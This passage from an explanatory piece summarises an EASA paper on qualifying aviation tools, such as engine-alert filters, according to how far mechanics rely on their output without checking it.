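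A paper that EASA (2026) presented to aviation authorities in the same month gives a better idea of the questions a filter's maker would have to answer. It suggests asking whether the tests cover abnormal and borderline conditions, how the operator will detect changes in the data after installation, and whether the role left to the human is realistic. The agency warns that people may trust a system's output too much, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

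The same paper proposes that the amount of evidence required for a tool depend on how far people rely on its output unchecked. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces, but it does if a safety-related task relies on its output without that check. A program that ranks engine alerts for a mechanic who reads all of them might therefore not need qualification. One that discards alerts before the mechanic sees them probably would, and auditing 300 of them a month would not change that, because the mechanic would still rely on the rest unchecked.
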